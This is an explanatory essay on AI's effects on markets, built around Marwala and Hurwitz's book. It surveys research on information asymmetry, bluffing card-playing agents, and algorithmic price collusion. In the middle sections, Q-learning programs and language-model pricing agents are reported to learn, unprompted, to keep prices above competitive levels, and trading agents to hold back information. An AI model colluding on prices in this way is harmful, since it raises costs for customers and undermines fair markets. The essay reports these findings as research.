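Less asymmetry should make these trades cheaper. Share dealers risk trading with someone who knows more than they do, and they cover the resulting losses through the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. If that risk falls, they can narrow the spread. Market participants told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 2024 that narrower spreads were among the benefits of AI.

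### Would AI agents know the same things?

The discussion so far has followed Marwala and Hurwitz in assuming that agents are equally capable, but real firms are not. The IMF points out that some financial firms have large amounts of trading and client data that nobody else can see, and that the high fixed costs of advanced AI favour the biggest firms. Similarly, in Zhang and Zhang's model, a firm with more accurate estimates than its rivals can attract the best workers, which creates a new asymmetry between firms.

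A tool that is open to everyone can still have unequal effects. According to *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025), hedge funds that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT's launch earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what a fund's risk would explain) 3–5% a year higher than hedge funds that did not. Other investment companies that adopted it saw no significant gain. The paper attributes the advantage partly to the hedge funds' staff with AI skills.

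Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, separates two kinds of knowledge that Marwala and Hurwitz treat as one. All investors in Shimao's model have the same public records, but some have AI that can analyse them better. Each investor also has a private clue, such as what a visit to a supplier revealed about its orders. In the simplest version, an investor's position $h$ responds to the clue $s$ as follows:

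$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial s} = \frac{\beta}{\gamma v}$$

Here $\beta$ is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast, $v$ is the uncertainty that remains and $\gamma$ is how much the investor dislikes risk. If AI has already worked out from public reports that sales are strong, the visit adds little and $\beta$ falls. $v$ falls too, which encourages bigger trades, but Shimao proves that under the model's assumptions the fall in $\beta$ has the larger effect. Investors therefore trade less on their private clues, and prices reveal less about those clues.

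At the same time, trades based on better analysis of public data move prices, so less capable investors can learn things from prices that they could not have worked out alone. In one calculation, the spread of advanced AI reduced the information that prices add to the best public analysis by about 13%, but increased what a less capable observer could learn from prices by about 36%. In that calculation, AI narrowed the gap in analysing public data but made private facts harder to infer from prices.

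Shimao also found that the advantage of better AI shrinks as others adopt it. In simulated markets with neural networks, the benefit of upgrading fell by 44%. This brings the agents closer to equality, as Marwala and Hurwitz would hope, but they still don't have each other's private clues.

Hurwitz and Marwala's earlier paper, *Learning to Bluff* (2007), shows how much those clues can matter. They built AI agents that played Lerpa, a game in which each player gets three cards and chooses whether to play or fold. A player who stays in and wins nothing loses three chips. The agents were neural networks of the same design, and they learned by predicting how many chips each choice would bring.

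In one hand, an agent named Randy stayed in with weak cards. Another agent, Roderick, folded a good hand, and AIden, which had the strongest cards, won everything. The agents replayed the hand many times. When Randy eventually folded, Roderick immediately began to play. Hurwitz and Marwala conclude that Randy had been bluffing and scared Roderick off.

It may simply have been a bad bet, since Randy lost chips each time and then stopped. Either way, Roderick folded a good hand because it could not see Randy's cards, even though both agents had the same design. Similarly, a company and its investors could use identical AI, but the company would still know more about its own accounts and might profit from giving a misleading impression of them.

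Participation also collapsed in the card game. When Hurwitz and Marwala first put one learning agent at a table with three that played at random, it lost chips and soon stopped playing. They had to force it to play its first 200 hands so that it could learn. An agent can evidently stop trading because it expects to lose, without being any better informed.

### What has happened to trading volume?

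Most evidence from real markets suggests that AI does not reduce trading, but none of it comes from a market made up only of AI agents. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) looks at exchange-traded funds, investment funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. AI-driven funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed share funds took much longer than a year.

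Those AI-driven funds were tiny, holding under $1 billion in total. The IMF also cites a contrary 2022 study by Chen and Ren, which found that AI-powered mutual funds traded less than similar funds with human managers. How often a fund trades may depend more on its strategy than on whether it uses AI.

ChatGPT outages make a better test because they briefly take AI away from investors who normally have it. Researchers at Singapore Management University found that stock trading fell by roughly 10% of its average level during outages. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He found a 5.6% fall in trading by retail investors (individuals who trade for themselves). So investors trade more with access to ChatGPT than without it, at least in the short run. Some may only have postponed their trades until the service returned, and the traders were people consulting ChatGPT rather than AI agents.

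*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) provides some evidence of less trading. It examines reports by financial analysts before and after the data company FactSet added AI to its platform. AI-assisted reports led to 21% less abnormal trading (trading above the usual level), relative to the average. But the analysts' forecasts also became less accurate relative to those of their peers, so investors may have reacted less because the reports were less useful, rather than because everyone was equally well informed.

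### Asymmetric understanding

Equal information may not be enough if one side cannot follow how the other thinks. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) calls this problem "asymmetric understanding" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*. He presented the idea in August 2026 at Jackson Hole, the annual meeting of central bankers in Wyoming. In ordinary information asymmetry, two people know different facts but describe the world in the same terms. Under asymmetric understanding, an AI agent can predict how people will respond, but people systematically misread the agent because they cannot translate its way of deciding into their own concepts.

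Brunnermeier's example is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators first took for a mistake but that later helped it win the game. Everyone could see the whole board, so there was no information asymmetry. Two traders with identical data could likewise interpret it differently.

He does not think everything that is hard to explain is dangerous. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and the explanation did not change how they prescribed it. But unlike aspirin, a trading agent might change its behaviour in response to what people expect of it.

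In Brunnermeier's adverse scenario, people can no longer tell what information lies behind a price. Traders with weaker AI may then leave the market or move to separate venues that exclude AI, and it becomes harder for everyone to buy and sell. Trading falls in this scenario too, but because information asymmetry gets worse. He offers the scenario as something to prepare for, and thinks the advantages of AI in finance, such as cheap personal advice and better fraud detection, "likely outweigh the downside risks."

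His argument is conceptual, and Shimao's results give some reason to doubt that prices must become harder to read. In the neural-network markets, prices became more useful to observers with limited computing power as advanced AI spread. These observers only needed a reliable pattern linking prices to later dividends, not an understanding of how the other traders made decisions. However, Shimao held the traders' strategies fixed while measuring this, and agents that kept changing their strategies could break the pattern.

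## What risks come with AI-set prices, and what does "Skynet" mean here?

AI can raise prices by letting a firm work out what each customer would pay, or by learning not to undercut the firm's competitors. Marwala and Hurwitz predicted personalised prices, but they do not mention collusion in their draft introduction or in the abstract of the pricing chapter. Despite the subtitle "Skynet in the Market", they do not seem to argue that AI will escape human control.

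### A price for each customer

An ordinary demand curve shows how much all customers together would buy at each price. In their draft, Marwala and Hurwitz write that companies such as Amazon can now collect enough data to estimate a separate curve for each customer and set that person's price from their past behaviour. Prices would no longer come from aggregate supply and demand. They link this change to online shopping in the pricing chapter's abstract.

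Suppose three buyers value a good at $10, $8 and $5, and each unit costs the firm $4. If the firm must charge everyone the same, its best price is $8. It sells two units and makes $8 in profit, and the buyer who values the good at $10 gains $2. If the firm knows all three valuations, it can charge $10, $8 and $5. Its profit is then $6 + $4 + $1 = $11, and the buyers gain nothing. The total gain rises from $10 to $11 because the third buyer now gets the good.

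The firm's estimates have to be accurate. If it charges the middle buyer $9 by mistake, it loses that sale and makes only $7, less than it made with a single price. It also has to prevent resale, or the buyer who pays $5 could buy a second unit and sell it to the one who would pay $10. This is a form of arbitrage, which means buying something cheaply and selling it for more elsewhere. Marwala and Hurwitz expect AI to reduce arbitrage and make markets fairer, but personalised prices create the price differences that make arbitrage possible.

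Competition limits personalised prices too. If another shop sells the same good for $6, nobody will pay this firm more than $6, however much it knows about them. Aggregate supply and demand therefore still affect what the firm can charge, through other sellers' prices. However, the economist Daron Acemoglu warned in a VoxEU column that collecting customer data can weaken price competition when a market has only a few sellers.

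Firms that use AI to set prices are easier to find than firms that demonstrably personalise them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI determines some of its domestic fares. Such a fare could still be the same for everyone who searches at the same moment. When the burger chain Wendy's announced a test of "dynamic pricing" in 2024, customers called for a boycott, and the company said it had only meant to offer discounts at quiet times, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *When AI knows what you'll pay*. Dynamic prices change over time rather than from person to person, so the episode shows how much customers dislike unpredictable prices but not how common personalised ones are.

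### How pricing programs learn to collude

Marwala and Hurwitz recommend multi-agent simulation for studying prices, because a market with many strategic buyers and sellers is hard to analyse otherwise. A simulation can show how prices fluctuate as well as where they settle. Other researchers have since run many such simulations, and prices in them have often settled well above the competitive level.

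Suppose two shops each earn $50 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $80 that day. But if the other responds with a price war that leaves both earning $20 a day for five days, the first shop gains $30 and then loses $150, compared with keeping its price high. Two patient shops may therefore keep prices high without discussing it. Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing programs learn to do this without being told to.

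The best-known demonstration is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation. In the main experiment, two programs sold similar products and chose from 15 prices. Each program remembered both sellers' previous prices, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. After each round, it updated its estimate for the price it had just charged:

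$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the price charged, $\pi$ is the resulting profit and $s'$ is the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and $\delta$ is the weight on future profit. The last term allows collusion to develop. A price cut may raise $\pi$ today, but if it leads to an $s'$ in which the other seller charges little, the estimated value of the cut falls.

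The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to whichever price had the highest estimate. Across the learning settings tested, they ended up with 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over competing firms. In one typical setting, the share was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The programs might have charged high prices only because they had not learned to undercut each other. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory or were set to give little weight to future profit, most of the extra profit disappeared, as expected if the threat of retaliation was keeping prices up.

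### Do the simulations carry over to real markets?

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, so one objection is that they learned too slowly to matter. That many rounds would take more than 19 months if prices changed every minute, and over 2,300 years if they changed daily. However, prices started to rise much earlier, and newer methods are faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that a more advanced learning algorithm could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price a minute. But only 36% of Frick's simulations produced programs that had learned to punish a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable.

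Language models may not need this long training. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiment on whether such models collude on prices by themselves. They found that the models did, even when the wording of the instructions varied.

A further objection is that most simulations pit a program against a copy of itself, whereas real firms differ. Keppo and colleagues tested this with the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the formula for demand. The researchers instructed some agents to be "patient", maximising profit over a long period, and others to be short-sighted. The table shows how far prices ended up above the competitive level.

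| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| Two short-sighted language models | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
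| Five patient language models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, as did having more than three sellers. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Simulations with identical sellers may therefore exaggerate the risk of collusion in a varied market, but not in one where a few firms give similar models similar instructions and data.

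How a firm connects the model to the market also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer, which should make high prices especially hard to maintain. Most of the standard learning programs they tested ended up near the competitive price. After 10 million rounds, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded an algorithm called UCB, but two copies of UCB kept prices close to the maximum.

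Language models kept prices high when they set a new price every round and saw the prices both sellers had charged in recent rounds. They moved towards competitive prices when they instead received summaries of past results and chose a mix of prices to use for the next 25 rounds. When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different setups, one sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both still charged well above cost. A regulator who checked only the model and its instructions could miss these effects.

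Evidence from real markets is limited. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted them. Collusion would produce this pattern, but what the algorithms learned can't be inferred from the margins alone. Algorithms may also push prices down. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports some evidence that they make rents respond faster to the market, which can lower rents in a downturn. Fisher also cites theoretical models in which cartel members with better forecasts are more tempted to cheat when they expect high demand.

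### Traders that hold back

Collusion among traders is a more direct problem for the book, because Marwala and Hurwitz expect that more AI traders will make markets more efficient. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that used Q-learning and knew exactly what an asset was worth. The speculators traded alongside others who bought and sold at random or ignored news, while a market maker set the price based partly on total orders.

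A speculator who buys heavily pushes the price towards the asset's true value, which leaves less profit for everyone who knows that value. If all the speculators trade cautiously, they earn more. The programs learned to trade cautiously in two different ways.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news, the last price showed whether someone had traded heavily. The programs traded cautiously until the price moved too much, then all traded heavily for a while as punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

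With more random trading, the programs could not detect cheating, but a learning error had a similar effect. A program that lost money on a large order through bad luck stopped placing such orders and never found out that they were usually profitable. If it made money through good luck, it kept placing them until it had a realistic estimate of their profitability. The result was a lasting bias against large orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

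In both cases, stronger collusion made prices less informative and the asset harder to trade. So even traders with perfect information may keep much of it out of the price. However, the experiment compares these programs with speculators who compete fully, so it does not show that the programs are worse for a market than human traders.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues say their programs made no agreement: "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their "artificial stupidity" might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires punishment. The word doesn't change the effect on other traders, but it matters in court because competition law mostly looks for communication or shared intent, and so may not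 cover programs that reach the same result without either.

### What "Skynet" means here

TechCentral, a South African technology site, mentions Skynet from the *Terminator* films among popular portrayals of machines taking over, so a reader might expect the book to warn about trading systems that escape human control.

There is little sign that the book discusses a loss of control over AI. In the draft introduction, the publisher's description and the abstract of *Introduction to man and machines*, the word "Skynet" appears only in the book's title. The abstracts of the chapters on pricing, rational choice, information asymmetry and market efficiency do not mention a loss of control. The full chapters are behind a paywall and may say more, but this is evidently not a main theme.

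"Skynet in the market" is probably just a colourful name for machines replacing people as the main economic decision makers. Marwala and Hurwitz discuss how economics changes when that happens. The closest the draft comes to a machine uprising is a joke, in which they quote Marx's call for workers to unite and suggest that he would have written "Artificial intelligent machines of the world unite" if he had foreseen AI.

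The main harm Marwala and Hurwitz mention is unemployment. In his 2015 paper on economic theory, Marwala wrote that AI in manufacturing "will result in extensive job losses". The draft predicts "human empty factories" in the same sentence as driverless cars and life-extending medical monitoring. Neither text estimates how many jobs will disappear or suggests how to help the people who lose them. The draft also calls inequality a major problem, but links it to large multinationals, finance and advertising rather than AI.

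The book's final chapter, *Future work* (2017), proposes that automation in a firm or an economy has a limit, which, according to the abstract, depends on advances in technology and on which human attributes machines can take over. For example, a warehouse might automate lifting long before it could automate calming an angry customer. The abstract does not call for restrictions on automation.

Marwala has since written about automation for a wider audience. He argued in *The fourth industrial revolution and the prospect of human irrelevance* that people underestimate the change and that South Africa must adapt now. He was more optimistic in a 2019 article for the magazine of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, writing that Aldous Huxley, who feared that technology would make people passive, had probably not anticipated that they would adapt and stay actively involved. He came closer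 to the Skynet theme in a 2024 Daily Maverick opinion piece with Busani Ngcaweni, *Movies and robotics foretold the 4th Industrial Revolution*. Its full title adds that "we should heed their warnings".

In June 2026, Marwala raised the concern that firms in a market rely on similar models. The pricing experiments give this concern some support, because two matching language models kept prices higher than most mismatched pairs did.
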